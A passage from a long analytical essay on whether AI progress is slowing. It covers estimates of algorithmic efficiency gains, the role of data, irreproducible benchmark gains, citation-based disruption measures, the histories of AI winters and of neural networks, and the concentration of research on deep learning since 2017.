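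- The switch from LSTM to Transformer saves a factor of 352.
- A better balance between parameters and data saves 3.7. Researchers at OpenAI had recommended in 2020 that larger budgets go mostly into larger models, and DeepMind's Chinchilla study corrected this in 2022.
- All other changes together save 2.6.

The product is about 3,360, and the first two items account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. If these estimates are right, most of the measured progress in pretraining methods over a decade came from one architecture and one correction to a scaling recipe.

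The weak point is the extrapolation, which extends results from tiny models over about five orders of magnitude. Anson Ho, lead author on the 2024 estimate, calls it heroic for that reason in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two curves' slopes by 25% either way and found that the two changes still accounted for most of the gains. That check covers errors in the measured slopes, but not whether the curves stay straight beyond the measured range. The earlier estimate of 22,000 is also 6.5 times their total. Better data, which they did not test, or many small innovations could explain the gap.

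### Why a gain that appears only at scale has no clear owner

Suppose a new method is no better than the old one in a small model, but its advantage grows tenfold with every hundredfold increase in compute. A lab adopts the new method and also trains with 10,000 times as much compute. The table shows the effective compute in each case, with the small model trained by the old method set at 1.

| | Small budget | Budget 10,000 times larger |
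|---|---|---|
| Old method | 1 | 10,000 |
| New method | 1 | 1,000,000 |

The total gain is a factor of a million, or six powers of ten. If we count the budget increase first, scaling contributed four powers of ten and the change of method two. If we count the change of method first, it contributed nothing and scaling contributed all six. For their second calculation, Ho and colleagues use Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages each contribution over the possible orders. Here it would credit the method with a sixth of the gain. That is a reasonable convention, but the laboratory could not have achieved the millionfold gain without both changes.

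Measured progress also depends on which model is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same methods. Their efficiency rises by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage grows with size, but it does not rise at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. A chart of algorithmic progress can therefore climb for years after the last new idea, as long as models keep getting larger.

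Causation may also run the other way. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were increasing the scale. With a fixed amount of computing power, they might have looked for and found different methods. The past dominance of methods that work best at large scale would then be little evidence of which other ideas were available.

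These results support the first claim of the scarcity argument more than the last. They make it likely that most of the gains in pretraining came from applying a few ideas at ever larger scale. But Gundlach and colleagues also conclude from them that an important idea may look unremarkable in the small experiments where researchers first try it. Some ideas, they add, might even do worse than existing methods until someone uses enough computation on them. If computation stops growing, such ideas will be harder to find and will bring smaller gains. Nobody can be sure that all the present candidates have failed until someone has tested them at scale.

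### Newer estimates and the part played by data

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, to its training computation, release period and developer. A tenfold increase in computation multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.2. Methods shared across the industry improved efficiency 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or about threefold a year, close to the 2024 estimate. But training computation for the best models grew nearly 5,000-fold, so scaling explains 80% to 90% of their performance.

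The factor of 5,000 compares Meta's Llama 2 70B with GPT-4.5, and it depends on an outside guess because OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's size. If the true figure were 500, scaling would still outweigh shared progress, by about three to one in powers of ten instead of four to one. A more serious problem is that the analysis assumes a single slope for the effect of computation across all models and periods. Any gain from the Transformer making large amounts of computation more productive is therefore counted as scaling. GPT-4.5, the best model at the end of the period, also had no reasoning training.

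Better methods show up more clearly in models that use less computation, so people who judge progress only by each year's best model miss most of their effect. Mertens and colleagues found that, among the main developers, the computation needed to reach a low but fixed MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold during the study period. They also found that, within the same company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used its computation 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

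Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may be better data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that the term is misleading when it covers all progress that added computation doesn't explain. Patel and Han (2026) tested this idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by combining public training recipes and public text collections from different years. They trained models on each combination, using up to 10^19 operations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Making both changes cut it by a factor of only about 15, rather than the 44 expected if the two gains multiplied.

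The comparison puts work on models at a disadvantage. Models of this size gain nothing from changes that keep enormous training runs stable, and Patel and Han think that the main value of model research was to make larger amounts of computation usable at all. Small models also benefit more from careful selection of text, since they can absorb less of it. Still, the result suggests that progress can come from patient filtering of web pages, without a new concept or a larger computer, which the scarcity argument overlooks. Filtering has its own limit, because most of the collections are selections from the same crawl of the web.

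All of these rates are uncertain. Ho concedes that one criticism of his method, by the economist Parker Whitfill, could mean the true rate is up to nine times slower than he estimated. His best guess is that the efficiency of all training, including the later stages, improves tenfold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. Agreement between studies is also less reassuring than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three well-known estimates, which all put the halving time at six to eight months, measure different things. Two measure how efficiently a model can be trained, and one measures how efficiently it can be run.

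### Advances that did not survive a second test

A count of breakthroughs also depends on whether the reported gains are real. The best-documented case is pruning, which removes parameters from a trained network to make it smaller and reduce the computing needed to run it. *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning* (Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 81 papers, which reported results on 195 pairs of network and dataset. The most common pair appeared in only 22 papers. A quarter of the papers did not compare their method with any other pruning method, and another quarter compared it with only one. Some authors had reinvented techniques from the 1980s, including the rule of removing the smallest parameters, which a well-known 2015 paper reintroduced.

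According to a report in Science, quoted in Slashdot's *Eye-Catching Advances in Some AI Fields Are Not Real*, there was no clear evidence of improvement over ten years. Blalock and colleagues were more cautious. They found that many pruning methods could shrink a network with little loss of accuracy, but that the comparisons were too inconsistent to show how far the methods had improved. John Guttag, one of the researchers, suggested that poor measurement might explain the stagnation, because people cannot easily improve what they cannot measure.

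Other groups found similar problems around the same time:

- Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, tuned an ordinary LSTM carefully, and it beat newer designs that had claimed to surpass it.
- Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, examined 18 neural recommendation systems. They could reproduce seven with reasonable effort, and simple older methods often beat six of those.
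- Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, retested methods for judging how similar two images are, and found that many years of reported gains were marginal at best.

The usual cause is that researchers spend weeks finding good settings for their own method but run the older one with its published settings. In 2023, three years after the review, *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing* was still trying to establish what a fair comparison would be. Gundlach and colleagues mention a 2025 study in which a simple optimiser, long thought unsuitable for Transformers, came close to the standard one once its settings were right. They admit that their own LSTMs might have scaled better with more tuning, which would also shrink the Transformer's lead.

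Pruning later improved on a common test. In 2023 Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh presented SparseGPT, a method that removed half of the roughly 175 billion parameters in the largest language models they tested, without retraining and with little loss of accuracy. Removing the smallest parameters from the same models reduced their accuracy far more. So the earlier confusion did not prove that the field had run out of ideas.

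Retests like these mostly reduce the size of small advances, so a record score is not necessarily a breakthrough. But other laboratories reproduced the large gains of AlexNet and the Transformer within months and built on them. Careless tuning is unlikely to produce a large gain that others can reproduce and apply to other problems.

### Whether papers are becoming less disruptive

The most cited evidence that breakthroughs are becoming rarer in science as a whole is *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023), which used citations to analyse 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Its measure, the CD index, is based on the idea that a disruptive paper makes earlier work less relevant, so later authors cite it without citing its sources. A consolidating paper builds on its sources, so later authors cite both.

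To calculate the index for a paper, one takes all the later papers, usually over five years, that cite it or any of the works in its reference list. The index is

*CD* = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

where *a* is the number that cite the paper but none of its references, *b* the number that cite both, and *c* the number that cite only the references. If the numbers are 30, 20 and 50, the index is 0.1. It runs from −1 for a purely consolidating paper to 1 for a purely disruptive one. Between 1945 and 2010 the average fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences.

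Holst and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, attribute most of this fall to missing data. If a database lists no references for a paper, *b* and *c* are zero, and the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Many such papers do have references that the database failed to record, and these gaps are more common for older papers. Suppose every paper with recorded references scores 0.02 in all years, and the share of papers without them falls from 30% to 2%. The average score then drops from 0.31 to 0.04, although the science has not changed.

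Park and his co-authors replied in 2025 that a decline large enough to matter remains when those papers are left out. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) point out in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* that longer reference lists can also lower the index, because the more works papers cite, the more likely a later paper is to share a reference with an earlier one. The size of the real decline is therefore still in dispute, but it is probably much smaller than the original averages suggest.

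The index also measures something narrower than breakthroughs. Park, Leahey and Funk give the 1953 paper on the structure of DNA a score of 0.62 and a 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham a score of −0.22. The 1965 paper turned a recent theorem into a practical way to calculate the properties of molecules and solids, and much of chemistry and materials science now depends on it. It scores low because later authors usually cited it together with earlier work. AlexNet and reasoning training also made older concepts practical, so an index of this kind could easily miss them. The 2023 study's data end in 2010, before either existed.

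Park, Leahey and Funk found that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents per year stayed roughly constant while total output grew enormously. If their measure is sound, breakthroughs became a smaller share of output but came about as often as before, which suggests falling research productivity more than a shortage of new ideas.

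## Changes of research direction: the downturns of the 1970s to 1990s and the concentration since 2017

A field can also look stalled because its researchers have changed direction. How this misleads an observer depends on what has changed.

When researchers change methods, the old method yields fewer papers and smaller gains, even if progress on the problem has sped up. When they change goals, progress on the old goal stops because few people still pursue it. A change of name affects only how much work is counted under the old name. In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh recounts that companies in the 1990s kept selling the idea behind expert systems under the name "business logic". When people or funders leave, work may stop at the best-known laboratories and grow at others.

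Names are an especially poor guide in AI. In his talk *Artificial Intelligence*, Haigh argues that whether people called work AI depended more on who did it, where, and who funded it than on its technical content. In one of his examples, ARPA (later DARPA) treated its 1970s speech recognition programme as AI, while IBM did not think of its own speech research as AI.

### The disputed winter of the 1970s

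The first AI winter is usually dated from 1974 to 1980 and attributed to Lighthill's report and a loss of American military funding. Neither is good evidence that research had stopped producing results.

Lighthill condemned only part of the field. According to the Royal Society, he saw real gains in factory automation and thought that psychology and neurology had benefited from computers. He was far more dismissive of "pure" AI research, which was meant to join these two sides in a general science of machine intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence*, he described his survey as a lay person's impression after two months of reading and discussion, which might help other lay people on the research council prepare for specialist reports. In *What is science for?* (2020), the historian Jon Agar questions the survey's independence, showing that the council had steered its direction beforehand.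 He also traces the criticism to a principle Lighthill held throughout his career, that the best research stays close to practical problems. Lighthill was therefore arguing about the direction of research as much as reporting on its pace.

In a letter written about ten years later, which Agar quotes, Lighthill claimed that the "change of direction" after his report had greatly helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, with Michie on the sidelines. Lighthill was not a neutral judge of his own report's effects. In October 1982 Peter Swinnerton-Dyer and Roger Needham, who had broadly agreed with Lighthill in 1973, recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

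In the United States, ARPA reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined. Most of the money went to MIT and Stanford, which did not have to compete formally for it or promise results. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that Congress, worried about military influence over universities, barred the agency in 1973 from funding research without a direct link to military needs. In *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, Olazaran (1991) dates the change earlier, noting that growth in American science funding slowed from about 1965 and that an amendment to the Pentagon's 1970 budget already required a direct military use. These rules applied to every subject the military funded, regardless of results. Funding also began to tighten years before Lighthill's report, so the report cannot have started the decline.

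Haigh's main evidence against a general winter is the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the ACM, the American association of computer scientists. The group had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report appeared in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership grew roughly 19% a year before the supposed winter and 23% a year during it. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, so the share of its members in SIGART rose from at most one in forty to one in eleven. Haigh also found that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in Google's collection of English texts through the 1970s. Growth in its use had stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, a period most histories count as a golden age.

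Membership measures interest, though, and interest can be highest when results are about to disappoint. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, just before a slump that Haigh himself accepts. He also concedes that the famous laboratories may have suffered in the 1970s, and he describes their results unfavourably. By his account, when researchers applied the new complexity theory to their key problems, they found that most were "NP-complete" or worse, meaning that no known method avoids a combinatorial explosion in every case.

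The figures show that people did not desert AI. It is unclear whether they achieved less, because nobody kept a series of test scores through the 1970s that could settle it. The change in method is clearer. Researchers turned from general reasoning procedures to writing down large amounts of knowledge about narrow subjects, which led to programs such as Mycin, for diagnosing blood infections. The medical programs would have looked like a promising start, though anyone waiting for a general reasoner would have seen a stall.

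### How researchers left neural networks and came back

At least within AI, the real downturn of the 1970s was in neural network research. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, an early neural network, with money from the US Office of Naval Research. His Mark I machine had a 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights (the strengths of its connections) and eight outputs.

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a book on what such machines could not do. A unit in a perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and switches on if the sum exceeds a threshold. Suppose a unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should switch on only when exactly one of them is 1. Call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *θ*. The unit must stay off when both inputs are 0, so *θ* cannot be negative. It must switch on for either input alone,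 so *a* and *b* must each be greater than *θ*. But then *a* + *b* is also greater than *θ*, and the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are 1. No choice of weights and threshold works, so the unit cannot be trained to follow this rule.

An extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. It switches on only when both inputs are 1, and the output unit then subtracts 2 from its sum. With the weights *a* and *b* equal to 1 and a threshold of 0.5, the output is right in all four cases. Minsky and Papert proved their limits for networks with one layer of adjustable weights. They offered only a pessimistic "intuitive judgement" about networks with more layers. Readers nonetheless took the book as proof that the whole approach was dead, though Papert (1988) later wrote that it had demonstrated "something much less than this".

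By the time the book appeared, few people were left to answer it. Olazaran interviewed many of those involved and followed the three main American groups:

- Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had taken its techniques into other branches of engineering.
- The Stanford Research Institute had lost its funding for a neural network machine in 1966, and its researchers had moved to robotics within symbolic AI.
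- Rosenblatt was still building perceptrons at Cornell, but he could not get money for a large one. The Office of Naval Research gave grants of about $40,000 to $50,000. ARPA could pay hundreds of thousands or even millions, but it had chosen symbolic AI.

Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in a 1970 review that an enthusiast would not consider a single layer a typical perceptron, and that the potential of larger perceptrons was "still mostly unexplored". Rosenblatt died in a boating accident the following year.

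Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that scientists can always keep a dispute going, so it ends when one side has gathered more allies and resources. People see that side as technically superior only afterwards. He attributes the way Minsky and Papert's proofs were read to the rise of symbolic AI and its need for legitimacy. In one of his examples, from 1976, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, counted the absence of competing hypotheses as evidence for their own, although competitors were absent partly because funders had stopped paying for their work.

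His account explains the reception of the book better than it explains why researchers left. They had tried for years to train networks with several layers and failed, and no ally could have removed that technical obstacle. Marshall Yovits, who had managed Rosenblatt's grants, told Olazaran that even with more money, a large machine would have been pointless with the hardware of the time. Still, the closing of the debate probably did some harm. In the 1970s Paul Werbos developed an algorithm similar to back-propagation, but met considerable resistance to applying it to neural networks. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published their back-propagation algorithm in 1986. If Werbos had found an audience, the field might have recovered some years earlier, although it would still have lacked the computers that made the method powerful.

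Research on neural networks continued in the meantime. Teuvo Kohonen, Stephen Grossberg and others studied them through the 1970s as models of memory and perception, far from the main AI laboratories and partly in Europe. The Office of Naval Research then supported the San Diego group to which Rumelhart belonged. One of its officials recalled that nobody was sure at the time the work would amount to anything. After 1986 the number of researchers grew quickly. By 1988 even DARPA had commissioned a study, whose leader thought that neural networks "will provide the next major advance in computing technology", according to Galanos in *To Have Done with The Metaphor of Summers and Winters*.

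A shortage of breakthroughs and a change of direction both contributed to this stall. The field needed a way to train networks with several layers, but few people were looking for one because most researchers had left. A survey of only the leading AI departments would have missed those who stayed, and would have found no sign of a recovery until it was well under way.

### The slump after 1986

Expert systems failed commercially because they cost too much to maintain, which had little to do with the supply of ideas. Haigh describes in Communications of the ACM how companies bought programs to replace scarce experts and then had to hire other scarce experts to maintain them. By 1989 DEC needed 59 technical staff to look after the rules of XCON, the best-known success, and few firms could afford that. Relational databases, which started in a similar way at about the same time, made Oracle one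 of the world's most successful companies, so customers had not turned against new software in general.

Public funding also changed direction. DARPA had promised Congress self-driving military vehicles as part of a large computing programme, but abandoned the main vehicle project at the end of 1987. It then redirected its computer research towards high-performance numerical computing. Galanos, drawing on a history of the programme, notes that DARPA's 1989 plan for the years to 1995 replaced the goal of "machine intelligence" with "software". Speech recognition had been making good progress under the same programme, so the change was partly in name only.

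Combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply after 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and fully recovered only in the early 2010s. By then, researchers were meeting at about a dozen specialised conferences on subjects such as robots, vision and neural networks instead of two general ones. Attendance at the two old conferences alone would therefore show a much longer slump than the total number of people working in the field. The decline was also less widespread than English-language histories suggest. In South Korea, AI publications and funding rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Haigh has found no evidence that established professors left AI in large numbers, even in the United States and Britain, but grants became harder to get, which left fewer openings for students and young researchers.

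Several lines of research did well during these years, mostly under names other than AI. One was Judea Pearl's work on probabilistic reasoning at the University of California, Los Angeles. Some earlier expert systems had used arbitrary rules to calculate how confident they should be in their conclusions. Suppose a burglar alarm goes off in 95% of burglaries and on 1% of nights without a burglary, and burglars come one night in a thousand. A rule such as "if the alarm sounds, there is a burglar, with confidence 0.95" is badly wrong, because false alarms far outnumber real ones. The true probability is 0.00095 / (0.00095 + 0.00999), or about 9%. Pearl's Bayesian networks link many such facts and update every probability correctly when new evidence arrives. He published the theory in 1988, and by 1995 it featured prominently in the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig that soon became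 standard.

IBM's researchers relied more on statistics and used little of the human knowledge. They needed a great deal of text to learn which words tend to follow one another, so they used 100 million words of documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself in an antitrust case. By 1984 their system could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe took all night to process each sentence. In the late 1980s they applied the same approach to translation, which ALPAC had thought hopeless in the near term. By about 1992 statistical methods had replaced hand-written grammar rules in most research on language.

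From 1996, banks could buy cheque-reading machines that used a digit-reading neural network developed by LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs. By then, neural network researchers had set up their own conference. Most of them felt more comfortable outside the wider AI community because it was so committed to symbolic methods. In 2011, a leading European AI conference tried to recruit machine learning specialists for its programme committee, but few were interested.

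The evidence for a change of direction is better here than for the 1970s, because there are results for both the methods researchers left and the ones they took up. Expert systems stalled, and so did Cyc, a project begun in the 1980s to encode everyday knowledge by hand. Cyc now has 30 million rules but has never learned to read books and newspapers for itself, which its founder had hoped it would do. In the same period, systems for speech, translation and handwriting went from laboratory demonstrations to products. Lost funding explains some of the slump, since funding fell before much of the work did, but it cannot explain why work on statistical methods sped up while work on coded rules slowed down.

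### Progress on what?

Not everyone regarded these successes as progress in AI. In 1991 Rodney Brooks, who later headed MIT's AI laboratory, complained that nobody talked any more about reproducing the full range of human intelligence and that the field had made "a retreat into specialized subproblems". He wanted researchers to start from simple creatures such as insects, which move about and cope with the real world despite their tiny brains. He thought robots should likewise become intelligent by acting in their surroundings instead of planning everything in an internal model.

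Brooks was right about the change of goal. There was almost no visible progress towards a machine with general intelligence in the 1990s, because few researchers were trying to build one directly. But working on narrower problems turned out to be useful. A subproblem such as reading digits has a right answer for every example, so researchers could tell which methods worked, and some of those methods proved to be general. LeCun's network for digits is a direct ancestor of AlexNet. Brooks's own approach also led first to a specialised product, the robotic vacuum cleaner, and his company had sold millions of them by the early 2000s.

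The linguist Noam Chomsky raised a different objection, that the successful systems explained nothing. Frederick Jelinek, who led IBM's speech group, had joked that its system improved every time he fired a linguist. At an MIT symposium in 2011, Chomsky said that researchers using statistical models of language counted it as success to approximate unanalysed data, a notion he called new in the history of science. He argued that someone could likewise predict a bee swarm's movements from enough hours of video and still not know why bees swarm.

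Norvig, then director of research at Google, replied in an essay the same year. He noted that nearly all the working systems for search, speech recognition and translation relied on statistics. He took their success as evidence, though not proof, that the models had captured something true about language, and he argued that science has always included describing facts carefully as well as explaining them. He also disputed Chomsky's 1957 claim that any statistical model must rate "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" just as improbable as the same words in reverse, since neither had ever occurred. Norvig cited a later model by Fernando Pereira that rated the grammatical version about 200,000 times more probable.

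Pereira's result refutes the 1957 claim but doesn't settle the larger dispute about two kinds of progress. Chomsky wanted scientific understanding, while Norvig could point to test performance and useful products. By Chomsky's standard, research on language had slowed or gone in the wrong direction even as its error rates fell. Pearl, whose own work had helped bring statistics into AI, later sided partly with the critics and described the newer methods as "just fitting a curve to data". The lack of understanding also makes forecasting harder. Without a theory of why a method works, forecasters have little besides past trends for predicting when it will stop working.

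### A field that converges

Deep learning has since brought these scattered lines back together. From 2010 it displaced older methods in vision, speech and text one after another, a sudden triumph for what *Neurons Spike Back* calls a "long-marginalized heterodox paradigm". Deep learning researchers now dominate the field, and Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* that this dominance endangers the next breakthrough. On this view, new ideas come from recombining existing ones, so a field in which everybody works on the winning approach uses up the ideas needed to produce its successor.

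Lu and colleagues analysed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. As keywords, they took the ten most characteristic words of each abstract, those frequent in it but rare in others. For each year, they counted the papers with each keyword and measured the inequality of these counts with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all keywords are equally common and close to 1 if a few account for nearly everything. The coefficient stayed flat through the AI winter, the rise of the Web and the success of AlexNet, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 between 2017, when the Transformer appeared, and 2025.

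A small example illustrates the size of this change. If four topics have 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the attention, the coefficient is 0.25. If five percentage points move from the smallest topic to the largest, making the shares 5%, 20%, 30% and 45%, the coefficient rises to 0.325. Attention is then clearly more concentrated, but still spread over several topics.

The coefficient can also rise just because more papers are published, without any convergence. Suppose half of all keyword mentions always go to one popular word and each of the rest goes to a different rare word. With four mentions, the counts are 2, 1 and 1, and the coefficient is 0.17. With forty mentions, the popular word has 20 and twenty rare words have 1 each, and the coefficient is 0.45, although the popular word's share is still half. The coefficient was flat before 2017, when computer science was also growing, which is evidence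 against this explanation. But Lu and colleagues checked only whether the result depends on the number of keywords per paper, and comparing equally large samples from each year would be more convincing.

AI's share of computer science papers also rose, from 40% in 2017 to over 55% in 2025, and citations became more concentrated. The share of all other computer science papers fell from 60% to about 45%, but their number still rose if the yearly total grew by more than about a third over those eight years.

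### Who moved into AI

Lu and colleagues also followed 3.7 million authors. Each year they labelled each author AI, systems or theory, according to the subject of most of that person's papers, and they counted a move whenever the label changed. Of the 918,862 moves, 54% were into AI.

The net shift into AI was smaller than this suggests, because moves out partly cancel moves in. If AI had gained nobody on balance, at most half of all moves could have ended there. The reported share of 53.81% implies that moves into AI exceeded moves out by at least 70,000 over 36 years, or about one net move for every fifty authors. The surplus is larger if many of the remaining moves were between systems and theory. AI had a net gain in every year of the data, so the inflow began before the Transformer.

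The labels are also broad. AI includes computer vision and language processing, but also recommender systems, spam detection and even QR codes. A security researcher who starts using neural networks to find spam may count as having moved into AI while still working on the same problem.

The study measures a researcher's "age" in years since first publication and finds that the probability of a move peaks at 31.8. That is late in most careers, although the study describes the typical migrant as a mid-career researcher. If the estimate is right, many of those who change direction are long-established scientists with a lot of earlier work to leave behind.

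### Whether larger breakthroughs use up ideas faster

Lu and colleagues measure the stock of ideas by treating every noun in titles and abstracts as an idea. A noun is established in a year if it appears in at least ten papers that year and at least ten the next. It counts as a new idea when it first becomes established, and it dies after three consecutive years without being established. The number of living ideas rose after AlexNet and again after the Transformer. Each time it followed an S-shaped curve towards a higher ceiling, then fell below the curve, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the Transformer. A similar fall seems to have begun for large language models before they reached any ceiling. Lu and colleagues conclude that each larger breakthrough captures more of the field's attention and exhausts its ideas sooner.

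Counting new nouns is a rough way to measure new ideas. "Transformer" and "attention" were ordinary nouns long before 2017, so the most important idea of the period may hardly register as new. "COVID" became established in 2020 and would count as a new idea in computer science. Lu and colleagues found the same cycles when they repeated the analysis with noun phrases, which partly answers this objection. But the threshold of ten papers stays fixed while the number of papers grows, so a rush of publications after a breakthrough pushes more words over it, whether or not they represent new ideas.

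The evidence for the downturns is also weaker than it looks. The curve for each cycle has six adjustable parameters, and the cycle from 2012 to 2017 has only about six yearly values, so the curve would fit almost any values. Lu and colleagues fitted no separate curve for large language models and admit that the period after 2022 is too short for a definite claim. The apparent downturn in that period may come from how they define an established noun. No noun can qualify as established in 2025, because that requires data for 2026. Whether a noun qualifies in 2024 depends on how many 2025 papers were already in the database copy, which dates from December 2025. Unless the researchers left out the final years, their curve would bend downwards even if there had been no real decline in ideas.

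Two breakthroughs and the beginning of a third are few cases from which to infer that bigger breakthroughs are exhausted faster. Lu and colleagues also found cycles in structural biology, after an advance in electron microscopy and after AlphaFold. But a dominant method can evidently restore part of the stock as well as use it up. AlphaFold introduced relatively few new terms and revived many that had nearly gone out of use, because researchers could return to proteins whose structures nobody had been able to solve.

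The study does not measure what AI systems can do. In the years when the vocabulary supposedly declined, systems were improving faster than before on the Epoch index, and reasoning training arrived in 2024, when research was most concentrated. Lu and colleagues could reply that reasoning training only extended the dominant approach, and that their claim is about what will eventually replace it. That makes their claim harder to refute, but it also means the study gives no reason to expect slower progress in the next few years.

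Lu and colleagues also suggest how the narrowing could sustain itself. Several leading conferences now require authors who submit more papers to review more. In a simulation with 100 scientists, five of whom share similar interests and submit ten times as many papers as the others, this rule makes the accepted papers cluster around the tastes of the five. The result depends heavily on the chosen settings. The simulated reviewers penalise a paper's distance from their own taste seven and a half times as strongly as its distance from its author's expertise, the model's measure of low quality. Lu and colleagues present the simulation as an illustration of what could happen, not a prediction.

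### Convergence as normal science

There is a reasonable case that convergence is healthy. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn called work within an accepted framework "normal science". When researchers stop arguing about foundations, they can divide up the remaining puzzles, compare results and pursue details that nobody would bother with otherwise. Scaling depends on such agreement, since thousands of people can share the same chips, software and tests only if they use similar models. Lu and colleagues accept that concentration can be efficient, but argue that a field can advance its current framework and still keep enough variety to build the next one. In their view, whether it does depends on conferences, employers and funders.

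The history of neural networks supports both sides. Symbolic AI dominated the leading departments in the 1970s about as thoroughly as deep learning does now. A successor still emerged, though the resistance to Werbos suggests that this dominance delayed it. Neural network research survived because a few people could pursue it cheaply, with other funders and in other departments. A rival to today's language models might need far more computation before anyone could tell whether it worked, and the people who control that much computation have mostly committed themselves to the existing approach. But the field is now so large that a small minority can still be many people: 3% of 100,000 researchers is three times as many as 10% of 10,000. It is hard to tell from the keywords of computer science papers whether enough of them are working on something different. The same measure would have missed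 much of the neural network research of the 1970s, because many of the people who kept it going worked in psychology, neuroscience and engineering.

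## Harder remaining problems and falling returns to research

A field can also slow down because the remaining work is harder, even if its researchers stay on the same problems with the same support. "Harder" can mean that some problems are hard for any computer, whatever the method, that new ideas get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones, or that each further gain from scaling an existing method costs more than the last. If ideas are getting harder to find, a field can still produce results at a steady rate for decades as long as research effort keeps growing. With scaling, the cost of the next step is fairly predictable, and progress lasts as long as somebody will pay for it.

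### Problems that are hard in themselves

Lighthill observed a combinatorial explosion in the programs of his day, and complexity theory, which took shape in the early 1970s, made the observation precise. Suppose a program must choose values for *n* yes-or-no variables so that a list of conditions holds. Checking a proposed answer is quick, but trying every combination takes 2^*n* attempts, about a million for 20 variables and a million billion for 50. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that this problem is NP-complete, meaning that a quick way to solve it would give a quick way to solve every problem whose answers are quick to check. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists. Much of planning, scheduling and logical inference contains problems of this kind.

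These results apply to the worst case. Real timetables and circuit designs have structure that the worst cases lack, and programs now routinely solve industrial problems with hundreds of thousands of variables. Learning can also narrow the search. With ten options at every step, a program that examines a million sequences can look only six steps ahead, but if a trained network reliably discards eight of the ten, it can look about twenty steps ahead. The number of sequences still grows exponentially, though more slowly, and the network occasionally discards the right option.

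Programs that play Go work roughly like this, so they get around the explosion but don't remove it. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) cites a survey of chess and Go programs in which exponentially growing computation produced only steady gains in playing strength. Theorem-proving, Lighthill's example of the explosion, has fared better than he expected. Naam reports that OpenAI has announced an AI-generated proof settling the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. One proof is little evidence of how often the search succeeds, but it would be hard to argue that the explosion puts advanced mathematics out of reach.

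The roboticist Hans Moravec described a different obstacle in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He observed that computers could do well on intelligence tests and at draughts but could not see or move about as well as a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution, which had refined perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years but abstract reasoning only very recently. The abilities people find effortless may therefore depend on the most complex mechanisms.

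Machines have since become much better at perception by learning from examples, as the results on photographs and telephone calls show. Progress on movement has been slower. The web holds billions of labelled pictures but few records of what a hand feels when it picks up a cup, and a robot cannot practise much faster than real time except in simulation. Even Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, an optimistic account from November 2026, says only that robotics looks "conquerable" with the current kind of AI.

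The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought the early successes had misled people. Programs of the 1960s solved small, artificial problems, and their makers called this a first step towards general intelligence. Dreyfus replied that someone who climbs a hill has no reason to think he will reach the sky by carrying on. He thought everyday understanding rests on bodily skill and a sense of what matters in a situation, which nobody could write down as rules.

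He was largely right about symbolic AI, and the long struggle to teach Cyc common sense supports his view. Language models avoided the obstacle he described, since nobody has to write the rules down, and they have progressed much further than his argument gave reason to expect. In mathematics, at least, early progress led to much more. Noahpinion quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on how models went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

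Dreyfus's warning still applies to anyone who infers from these successes that AI will soon master work whose results are hard to check. Naam accepts that AI is becoming superhuman in the most formal parts of mathematics. But he points out that even the strongest models need far more training data than people do, have trouble learning from ongoing experience, and fail unexpectedly on tasks people find simple.

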